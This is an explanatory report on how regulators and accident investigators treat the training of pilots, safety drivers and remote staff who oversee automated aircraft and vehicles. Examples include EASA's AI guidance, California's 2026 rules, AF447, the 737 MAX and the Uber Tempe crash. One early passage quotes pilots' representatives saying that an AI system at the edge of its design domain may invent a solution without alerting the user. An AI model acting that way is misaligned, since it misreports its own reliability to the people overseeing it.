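Suppose dirt covers the camera of a landing system. The system detects the poor image, warns the pilot that its guidance is unreliable, and suggests breaking off the approach and landing with a different aid. The pilot agrees and the aircraft climbs away. The pilot has to understand the warning and judge whether the suggestion is sensible, and a company can train pilots to do both with a checklist and a simulator.

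If the image is clear but the system lines up with the wrong pad without detecting a fault, it gives no diagnosis and proposes no remedy. HF-31 cannot help with a failure that the system doesn't detect, and HF-32 and HF-33 depend entirely on HF-31. A wrong diagnosis may be even worse, because the system then presents the pilot with a remedy for the wrong problem as if it were correct.

Learned systems are especially prone to this outside the conditions they were trained on. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that an AI system at the edge of its design domain may stop answering, or make up a solution without alerting the user. The technical point is sound, though pilots' unions have an interest in keeping pilots in charge.

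EASA offers a partial defence for models that a manufacturer cannot fully explain or assure. A separate monitor can check the model's output and hand over to a conventional backup. For example, a monitor might compare the camera's estimate of position with satellite navigation and raise an alarm when they differ by more than 30 metres. This would reveal some failures that would otherwise give no warning, but it would not detect an aircraft approaching the wrong pad 20 metres from the right one. EASA also suggests that manufacturers may let users switch off the AI function, but this helps only if the user has already noticed the error.

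The operator has to catch whatever the monitor misses, yet none of the five training provisions names this as something to practise.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements reach aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take Section 2 into account when it makes certain rules about AI used as a safety component. Articles 107 and 109 do much the same for road vehicles.

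Article 108 changes the parts of the Basic Regulation on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft, but not the part on pilot licensing. The rules for unmanned aircraft also cover remote pilots, so AI training might become a legal requirement for remote pilots before it does for pilots on board.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of their own tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. This list would make a good outline for a course, but the duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training is in Article 26. That duty is not carried into aviation law, because Article 108 carries over only Section 2 and Article 26 is in Section 3. Section 2 covers training mainly in Article 9, which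 includes it "where appropriate" as part of risk management.

EASA seems to be filling some of this gap with its own objectives. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list the objectives on new skills and de-skilling, along with ORG-07, alongside several articles of the Act, including Articles 9 and 14.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that a training programme for staff could be a good starting point. Such literacy is useful but falls far short of the ability to take over an aircraft. Article 2 exempts high-risk AI in some products, including unmanned aircraft, from most of the Act, so Article 4 may not apply to the people supervising that AI. In November 2025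 the Commission proposed softening Article 4 and delaying the high-risk rules, so companies relying on either would need to check the current consolidated text.

### What EASA proposed in 2025

In the same month, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which responds to the Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. It excludes systems that could fail catastrophically and systems that keep learning in service. The proposal would therefore not cover a learned flight-control system that could crash an air taxi, however well the company trained the pilot.

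The proposal's approach to human oversight concentrates on design. The system should explain its outputs, share an understanding of the situation with the user, allow tasks to move between them, and help to manage errors. EASA told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design are meant to ensure that operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* reports that some explanations have to come before the decision, so that there is time to intervene, and that the end user remains responsible at all times. This responsibility makes the lack of detail on training harder to defend, because a pilot who is responsible for a system's decisions needs practice at disagreeing with them.

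EASA would also require developers to retrain models offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. Each update would be a good time to check whether operators need retraining too. They might need only a written notice for a minor correction, but a simulator session for a change in how the system chooses landing sites.

Changes to pilot training would probably have to wait for a second proposal. NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that another notice would apply it to each aviation domain's rules in 2026. EASA says the work will affect aircrew and training organisations, among others. But EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed no second AI proposal at the end of May, and its September status paper mentioned only the first.

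EASA may not feel much urgency. Mitchell told Halldale that the agency expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. He suggests flight schools concentrate on Level 1 for now. Those dates look cautious given how fast AI is improving. Training rules also take years to write, so waiting for the first application would be risky.

### Level 3 and the remote human

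EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or not present. In September, EASA still called it a proposed issue.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes two forms of oversight in the draft. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system replaces the human monitor. EASA intends both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

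Remote oversight makes silent failures harder to catch. A pilot on board might notice that the aircraft is heading for the wrong pad, but a remote supervisor who waits for alerts will not be looking. Waymo's remote assistants, who respond to requests from the car, are in a similar position. Training people to spot subtle errors would achieve little if their job gave them no reason to watch. It would be more useful to teach them to understand an unfamiliar situation quickly, and to treat a call from a passenger or air traffic control as seriously as an alert from the system. The company would still need another way to detect silent failures.

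Delegated oversight could provide one, but only if the overseer fails in different ways from the system it monitors. Two models trained on similar images might both misclassify the same rooftop as a landing pad.

Pilots' associations, including the international federation IFALPA, object to handing over this much authority. In a joint position paper, ECA & IFALPA (2025) insist that humans keep full control in all operations and call for training that preserves core pilot skills. The case for preserving those skills holds even if regulators reject full human control, since someone may still have to take over at Level 2.

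### The FAA's position

The FAA has published less that is relevant to operators. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is mainly about how to show that an AI system is safe, and the part on workforce readiness concerns the agency's own staff rather than pilots. The FAA also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, whereas EASA writes about human-AI teams. Under the FAA's approach, AI would probably be taught as another aircraft system within the type rating. That is simple and practical, as long as the course covers the ways a learned system can be wrong without warning.

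### What a company still has to decide

The US powered-lift rule specifies how many hours a pilot must fly and who may conduct the test. European upset-recovery training has minimum hours of theory and flying. The AI provisions on training contain nothing comparable. They require companies to adapt their training but specify no scenarios, hours or pass marks. Under its wording, a company could satisfy ORG-07 with either a thorough simulator course or a slide presentation lasting one afternoon.

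There is a reasonable case for leaving this open. EASA's framework has to cover maintenance tools and air traffic control as well as aircraft, and no single list of scenarios would suit them all. A fixed list would also become outdated as models change. Airlines moved to evidence-based training partly because the old fixed exercises had become predictable.

But a regulator can set a minimum without choosing every scenario. It could require each recurrent check to include at least one unannounced silent failure in an AI function that the operator oversees. To pass, the operator would have to notice the error and act before the vehicle left its safe limits. The company could choose the failure and vary it between checks.

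Some of the evidence for choosing those failures should come from provision ORG-03, under which EASA wants organisations to monitor events in service for signs that safety margins are shrinking. Passing the results to the training department would take little effort and would apply the method behind evidence-based training to AI.

The regulator would also need to check the assumptions that manufacturers record under CO-01. A manufacturer's own test pilots may make a short course look sufficient because they are unusually skilled and know the system well. A fairer trial would use ordinary line pilots who have taken only the proposed course and would test them again several months later.

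## What road rules require of safety drivers and remote staff

Road regulators also leave most training decisions to companies, even in California, which has some of the most detailed rules. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the nation.

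California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for safety drivers, remote drivers and remote assistants during testing. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers commercial service and applies the same requirements to remote staff. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which have not changed, according to Inside Global Tech.

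The new rules greatly expand the training requirements for remote staff. The earlier California Code of Regulations covered this training in one sentence, which required a company to maintain a training programme and certify that each remote operator had completed enough training to do the job safely.

### Safety drivers

A company must normally test its cars for at least 50,000 miles with safety drivers before it can apply to test without them. Members of the public can ride in test cars if nobody pays, so a safety driver may be responsible for passengers too.

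Each safety driver needs a state permit and must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. Anyone convicted of drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years cannot be a safety driver. The company must enrol its drivers in a state scheme that alerts it to changes in their driving records.

The training programme must include behind-the-wheel instruction from an experienced driver on what the automation can and cannot do. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that safety drivers have to monitor the surroundings, the response of the steering and brakes, and how the automation drives. A good instructor might approach roadworks that have previously confused the software and ask the trainee to predict what the car will do. The instructor needs a good driving record and skill with the company's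 technology, but no teaching qualification.

The programme must also include defensive driving, with practical experience of recovering from hazardous scenarios. This is the nearest road equivalent of a pilot's upset training, but the rule doesn't specify the scenarios or the hours of training. A company could apparently comply with an ordinary skid course, which teaches people to control a sliding car. Safety drivers also need to practise taking the wheel from software that is steering smoothly towards a barrier, which a skid course doesn't teach.

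Finally, the company must match its training to the driver's experience with that type of system and to the system's technical maturity. The obvious use is to keep beginners away from early prototypes that make frequent mistakes. But mature software makes it harder to stay alert, so companies should change the training as the software improves rather than assume that a better system needs a less capable driver.

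Before the 2026 rules, *Section 227.36* of the California Code of Regulations already required companies to run a safety-driver programme and, by March 2024, to give the DMV a course outline and description. Companies must now also send the DMV any material change within 10 business days. The training rule doesn't require the DMV to approve the course, though the DMV could presumably refuse a permit if an outline were plainly inadequate.

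A change in reporting rules also affects safety drivers indirectly. Companies used to report "disengagements", which included occasions when a driver took over as a precaution. They now report takeovers only when the driver was responding to a system failure. The DMV concluded that the old reports gave little insight into safety, and they may have been a poor way to compare companies. Companies should still record precautionary takeovers for their own training, because these show what made an experienced driver uneasy.

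The DMV can now also order a company to put safety drivers back in its cars under certain conditions, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company that had gone fully driverless might have to recall people who had not supervised a car for a year, and the training rule would not require a refresher.

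### Remote drivers and remote assistants

California's training requirements for the two remote roles are almost identical. Staff begin with foundational training and an assessment covering the automated driving system, the tools for the job and escalation (passing a problem to someone better placed to handle it). They then train for particular types of task, and the company certifies them for each type separately. The company may assign staff only tasks they are certified for, and must keep an up-to-date list of each person's certifications.

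For example, a new assistant might hold a certificate for blocked lanes but not for collisions. This resembles a type rating on a small scale, and it stops a company from assigning its hardest cases to whoever is free. But requests may be mislabeled, as when a car reports a blocked lane and the obstruction is a crash with injured people in the road. The assistant has to recognize this and pass the case on quickly, so escalation may be the most important part of the foundational course. The rules don't specify when or how fast to escalate, and they let each company decide how narrowly to define a type of task.

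The two roles differ much more in who may do the job:

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | Same limits as a safety driver | No check required |
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Alerts to the employer about the driving record | Required | Not required |
| Fatigue | Company describes the risks and how it will reduce them | No specific requirement |
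| Staffing | Company describes the tasks and how it assigns people | Company describes how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs |

The DMV originally proposed permits for both roles but dropped the one for assistants after commenters argued that assistants don't perform the driving task. It added that high turnover would make individual permits a burden. The first reason is sound, since a clean driving record shows little about whether someone can interpret a camera image. The second is weaker because high turnover means that more of the people on duty are new, which is a reason to check their training more carefully.

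The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance also gives companies an incentive to classify a task as assistance. California counts any real-time braking, steering or acceleration as remote driving, so Waymo's prompt to move a stopped car forward at 2 mph seems hard to classify. Either way, the person giving the prompt needs to practise judging from delayed video whether the space ahead is clear.

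Remote staff may also hold a valid driving licence without knowing local traffic law. The California State Assembly reports that the DMV accepts foreign licences, so remote staff can work from abroad. Someone who has never driven in California may not know its rules on four-way stops or school buses. The required foundational topics don't include local traffic law, so companies with staff overseas should add it to their training.

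Few rules address fatigue. California doesn't limit the hours of remote drivers who handle robotaxis, although its taxi and ride-hailing drivers must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. No fatigue rule covers remote assistants, even though they can face one unfamiliar scene after another during a busy shift. Training can help staff recognise when they are too tired to continue, but they also need managers who will let them stop.

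### Answering emergency officials within 30 seconds

Since 1 July 2026, companies applying to test or deploy driverless cars have had to certify that their staff will answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The line must be open whenever a car is on a public road. An official standing beside the car must be able to reach someone just as quickly through a two-way voice device. These limits are demanding, given that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

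The person who answers the call must have "situational awareness" of the car. They have to identify it from a number plate or a hurried description, open the right cameras and understand what the caller can see. A realistic drill would give the trainee a wrong street name and place three of the company's cars nearby. It should also include a caller pretending to be a police officer, because staff need a way to check identity quickly.

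The company must have staff who can immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Staff need to practise each of these tasks separately.

Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car by bringing it to a controlled stop in its current path and keeping it there with the automation inactive. They need to learn where such a stop could cause harm. During a traffic stop, they may not move the car unless an officer tells them to. They must therefore practise rejecting the car's automated requests to continue, which goes against the habits they form on an ordinary shift.

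Moving the car takes more skill, since a remote assistant can only suggest a path. If the car has a steering wheel, the quickest way to move it may be for a firefighter to drive while the assistant explains how. Assistants should practise giving these instructions to someone who has never sat in the car, preferably a firefighter.

Several cars may need a remote worker's attention at once. San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA, 2025) described firefighters reaching an overturned vehicle and finding as many as five or six driverless cars lined up nearby. The firefighters could not quickly tell from outside whether each car would stay still, so they built barriers to protect themselves and their patients. A remote worker handling such a call should know how to keep all the cars stopped and tell the officer in charge which ones are secure.

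Officials can also send an electronic message closing an area to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The message may give an address, an intersection, coordinates or any other reasonable description, so someone may have to quickly turn words into a boundary on a map. This is one of the few common-cause exercises a company could run every week at almost no cost.

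The rules appear to leave a gap in who must be trained. The emergency-line rule refers to "remote operations support personnel", which California defines to include customer support staff and dispatchers, but the detailed training rules cover only remote drivers and remote assistants. A company could therefore have a customer support agent answer the line without taking the certified course, provided a qualified colleague was available to intervene. That would add a handover during an emergency. Anyone who answers the line should take the same training and be able to stop the car themselves.

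The certificate also doesn't show how often a company meets the limit. SFMTA asked the DMV to collect monthly figures on how many callers got through within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and how many waited longer, but the adopted clause still relies on the company's own certification. According to a California Legislature analysis, a 2026 bill, SB 1246, would require companies to keep data on remote staffing and response times. It would also require the highway patrol to approve manual override systems and the related training.

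### Germany and the UK

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the automation and approve manoeuvres. When the vehicle cannot continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre and supplies the information the supervisor needs to decide whether to approve it. If the vehicle puts itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must promptly contact the passengers and take any steps needed for safety.

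A technical supervisor's job is similar to that of a remote assistant in California, but the entry requirements are much higher. A 2022 ordinance requires technical supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, and a suitable driving licence. The manufacturer must offer training on how the vehicle works and on the supervisor's tasks.

An engineer should be better at working out how a damaged sensor affects the rest of the trip. The qualification is less relevant to calming a trapped passenger or understanding a fire officer over a bad connection, and requiring it could make a large remote centre hard to staff. Germany shares California's problem with silent failures, since the supervisor mostly responds to what the vehicle reports. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving on a five-year trial since December 2025.

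The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main responsibility on companies. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, a licensed company, which the Act calls the "operator", must oversee the journey and deal with problems. The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations, including what the operator's staff must be able to do. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

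Licensing the company avoids the paperwork of licensing every assistant, and the threat of losing the licence gives managers a strong reason to train people well. This approach works only if the regulator discovers bad training before it causes an accident. The UK still has time to write an independent test into its regulations.

### Voluntary standards and federal rules

Industry guidance is most developed for safety drivers. SAE J3018, from the engineering society SAE International, covers testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads. In 2019, the year after a fatal Uber test crash in Arizona, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE, published a best practice on selecting, training and overseeing safety drivers. In 2021, the British Standards Institution (BSI) issued PAS 1884, a guide to safety operators in UK trials.

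A company that follows the AVSC's guidance has to consider how it supervises safety drivers as well as how it trains them. This is important because California's training rule doesn't require a company to check whether a driver is still paying attention six months into the job, though the state does check the driver's record continuously.

These documents are voluntary but have some influence on the law. California requires each company to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe. The DMV says the required elements reflect AVSC best practices, but it does not require companies to follow any one standard. A company that ignored the industry guidance might have to explain why when it applied for a permit.

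US federal rules add little on training. The federal road safety agency collects crash reports, and federal limits on working hours apply to truck drivers. SFMTA (2025) told the DMV in June that it knew of no state or federal standards for remote driving equipment. In 2026, Senator Markey called for federal oversight of remote staff, but training is still mainly up to states and companies.

### How the road rules compare with aviation

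| Part of the requirement | US air-taxi pilot | California safety driver | California remote driver or assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the syllabus | Company or school, with FAA approval | Company, which sends the DMV an outline | Company, which describes the training to the DMV |
| Who examines | FAA inspector or authorised examiner | Company certifies that the driver finished the course | Company assesses and certifies its own staff |
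| Minimum hours | 35 as pilot in command of a powered-lift aircraft | None | None |
| Simulator | Level C or better where the pilot cannot train with dual controls | Not required | Not required |
| Rechecks | Every year, with instrument checks every six months for captains who fly on instruments | No interval set | No interval set |

Some of the difference is justified, because an air-taxi pilot cannot stop in mid-air, while a remote assistant usually advises a car that is stationary or moving slowly. Requiring 35 hours of practice to suggest a route around a parked lorry would be unreasonable.

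The lack of repeat assessments is harder to defend. California requires companies to review their first-responder plans at least once a year, but not to check whether remote staff can still carry them out. A remote assistant could pass an assessment on collisions, handle none for two years and remain certified. Software and tools will also change in that time. Companies must report material changes to the training course, but the rules don't clearly require staff who took the old version to retrain.

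The lack of a simulator requirement is odd for remote staff, because an ordinary workstation could reproduce their job, as it could for Wisk's supervisors, at far less cost than a moving cockpit. The nearest provision requires a company to describe in its safety case how it tests its incident response plans. The DMV gives simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples. But these test the plan, and a company could run one with only managers, without including the night shift.

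### Whether companies should set their own training

Companies have a good case for writing their own courses. Each has different software and screens, and its engineers know the most about how its system fails. As with aviation's AI rules, a fixed syllabus could soon be out of date.

Fixed minimums can also be poor measures of readiness. The self-driving truck company Plus told the DMV that miles driven should not be the only test of readiness, and that operational evidence such as safety cases and first-responder plans is more meaningful. The same argument applies to training hours, because a remote assistant may learn less from forty hours of easy requests than from four hours of difficult ones.

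SFMTA's strongest objection is that a remote driver's company decides both whether its equipment is good enough and whether the person can use it safely, whereas an ordinary driver has to show an examiner that they can drive a car legally. In its June letter, SFMTA also objected that the proposed rules set no limits on delay or on the number of vehicles per remote driver. The adopted rules require companies to report average and maximum delays between the vehicle and a remote assistant, but they set no limit on those delays.

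In December, the agency added that permit applications rely too much on general descriptions. It expected every company to state that its cars interact safely with first responders, while police officers still reported cars driving around them as they tried to close a road. A written description of a training course has the same weakness, because it can be accurate without showing whether the staff can do the job well.

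The companies' expertise is a reason to let them design the training, but not to let them assess the trainees as well. Aviation separates training from testing, and California could do the same without licensing every remote assistant. The DMV can already consult outside experts on safety cases, and it could ask them to observe a sample of certification tests or add a few unseen scenarios of their own.

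The emergency line would be even easier to test. An official could call it at three in the morning, describe a car at a real location, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can see the vehicle and stop it.

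## What accident investigations found about operators and their training

California judges a company's training largely by the company's own description of it. Accident investigators can judge training better because they can compare what an operator had practised with what the operator then faced. Four cases are especially useful: an airliner that stalled over the Atlantic, two crashes of a new Boeing model involving the same fault, a test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

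### Air France 447: a stall the crew did not recognise

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, and two co-pilots were flying the aircraft. The French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

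At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes, and the computers had detected conflicting readings. The pilot flying took control and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, his colleague said they had lost the speed readings. He noticed the climb and several times asked the pilot flying to descend, which slowed the climb for a while but did not stop it.

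A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust but kept raising the nose, which makes a stall worse. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was descending at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

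The original fault was that the displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most. The engines worked throughout. The crew could probably have waited it out by holding the aircraft's attitude and thrust roughly constant.

#### What the pilots could perceive

The screen that lists failures filled with messages about systems that had disconnected or degraded as a result of the fault, but no message identified the cause, which was that the airspeed readings disagreed. Two green guidance bars on the main display, which show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. Shortly before the long stall warning, they came back with a slight nose-up command, which contradicted the warning.

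The pilots also felt the aircraft shake, which on an A330 means a stall is near. But their theory courses had linked shaking to flying too fast as well as too slowly, and some of the pilot's actions were consistent with a fear of flying too fast. No instrument showed the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so the pilots could not check directly for a stall.

The stall warning became misleading late in the fall. It was designed to switch off when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

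Unlike his two colleagues, the captain joined the emergency partway through. He entered a loud cockpit with the aircraft near its normal altitude but falling fast, and his colleagues told him they had lost control. He needed to ask what had happened but had no time. A remote assistant who opens a camera feed partway through an incident is in a similar position, so remote staff should practise joining incidents late as well as watching them from the start.

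#### Why their training did not help

Both co-pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, the pilot flying four months before the accident. But crews knew the exercise was coming, and the simulator presented the fault as a simple disagreement between instruments, without the burst of warnings. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure they had practised, although one had noticed that the airspeed readings were gone.

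They had less training in stalls. Apart from basic flying lessons, they had practised them only in one or two simulator sessions, years earlier, while qualifying on a smaller Airbus. Those sessions took place at about 10,000 feet, where an aircraft has much more margin than at high altitude, and the trainees expected the stall warning and had prepared their response. Neither co-pilot had practised hand-flying at high altitude.

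The BEA found similar mistakes by other crews when it looked at earlier cases in which airliners had lost airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, and they had repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure. The investigators concluded that other crews could well fail to react to the first, brief warnings, as these two pilots did. This is some of the strongest evidence in the report because it comes from several flights, not just one crash.

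The BEA made 41 recommendations, many of them about search and rescue or recorders. On training, it asked the European regulator to require:

- regular practice at hand-flying an approach to a stall and the recovery, including at high altitude
- exercises in each degraded mode of the flight controls
- surprise in simulator scenarios, and simulators that reproduce abnormal situations more faithfully
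- common standards for selecting and retraining instructors

Upset training, described earlier, now covers much of the first item. The BEA also asked regulators to study an angle-of-attack display, a dedicated warning for this kind of fault, and changes to the guidance bars and stall warning, so it did not expect training alone to solve the problem.

Its broadest criticism was that written procedures rely on the pilot to first keep the aircraft under control and then diagnose the fault correctly enough to pick the right checklist. A badly surprised crew may do neither. Operators therefore need a first action that is safe to take before they know what is wrong, such as holding a known attitude and power setting in an aircraft, or keeping a stopped car stopped.

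### The 737 MAX: a system pilots had not heard of

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so it pushed the nose down in normal flight if that sensor gave a falsely high reading. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the false reading continued.

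The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped investigate both crashes. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, issued in September 2019, describes three flights on which the fault occurred.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off with the left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight, a stall warning, and his speed and altitude displays disagreed with the other pilot's. After several nose-down movements, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut power to the tail's trim motor and then restored it, but the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew to their destination using the manual trim wheel.

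The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the tail for 10 seconds, and they corrected it. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly corrected, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

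On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a sensor reading about 59 degrees too high. They discussed the cut-out switches and apparently used them soon after the second MCAS movement. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows brief electric trim movements, so power had probably been restored to the trim motor. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

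#### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing had told the Lion Air pilots nothing about MCAS. It expected crews to treat a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and so Flying reports that it left out specific training. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would:

- readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls
- need no exceptional skill or strength to do so
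- act immediately to reduce the force on the controls
- follow the procedure they had memorised

The FAA's guidance allowed these assumptions. It used the word "immediate" rather than a number of seconds, but a US House of Representatives inquiry reported in 2020 that four seconds was the figure used in practice. The inquiry also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator.

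Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test was too easy. It moved the tail as MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement, so the pilots felt one clear problem. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off speed and altitude alerts, all before MCAS activated. The most noticeable warnings drew attention away from the tail, and none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

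#### How much training could have done

The best evidence that pilots could manage the fault comes from the crew who did so the day before the crash. They had the same aircraft, the same bad sensor and no more information about MCAS than the crew who died. However, they also had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who had more attention to spare than the two pilots at the controls.

The Ethiopian crash is evidence against relying on information alone. In the four months between the crashes, Boeing and the FAA had told pilots to treat these symptoms as a runaway stabiliser. The crew seem to have recognised the fault and used the right switches, but without first returning the stabiliser to a position they could manage. An instructor can teach this order of steps in a single simulator session, and pilots are more likely to remember it from that than from a written bulletin.

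The NTSB made seven recommendations, mostly about how manufacturers test their assumptions. In one, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), it asked for better alerts, procedures "and/or training requirements, where needed" to deal with pilots who do not behave as the manufacturer expected. In others, it asked the FAA to develop stronger methods of checking manufacturers' expectations of pilots. The NTSB said the existing guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on the effect of several alerts at once.

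Indonesian investigators placed much of the responsibility on design and maintenance. The summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) describes an undisclosed system that relied on one faulty sensor, and a fault that went unrepaired because the defect entry after the earlier flight was incomplete. The captain of that flight had handled the failure and told an engineer about the alerts, but the next crew still received a defective aircraft. Companies should also train operators to report a failure properly after surviving it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), an aviation safety consultant said the findings confirmed failures by both Boeing and the FAA.

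Boeing first changed the MCAS software. According to Boeing, MCAS now works only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the tail further than a pilot can counter with the control column. When the FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, it also required every MAX pilot to train in a simulator. The exercises included a runaway stabiliser, use of the manual trim wheel and a false angle-of-attack reading at take-off. The last exercise is the most valuable because it presents the alerts together, as the accident crews experienced them.

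### Uber in Tempe: a trained safety driver who was not watching

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the safety driver's face.

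| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle; still predicts no collision | Looking down |
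| 1.5 | Returns to "other"; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle"; predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it struck her. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

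Each time the software changed the pedestrian's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to brake in the meantime. But the software did not alert the driver when the pause began.

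An attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian in time to stop. Investigators found a clear line of sight to her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. From 45 mph, it would need about 75 feet to stop, plus roughly 100 feet if the driver took 1.5 seconds to react, for a total of about half the distance available.

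#### Training that covered the right scenario

The safety driver had received more relevant training than either of the airline crews. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks. Trainees practised on a closed track with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, sometimes away from crossings, and learned to keep their hands just off the wheel and hold one foot over the brake. After passing a written test and a driving test, they worked on the road with a mentor. The safety driver had also completed refresher classes and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

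None of this helped, because the operator was looking at her phone. Records show her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge of the system as a factor and called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

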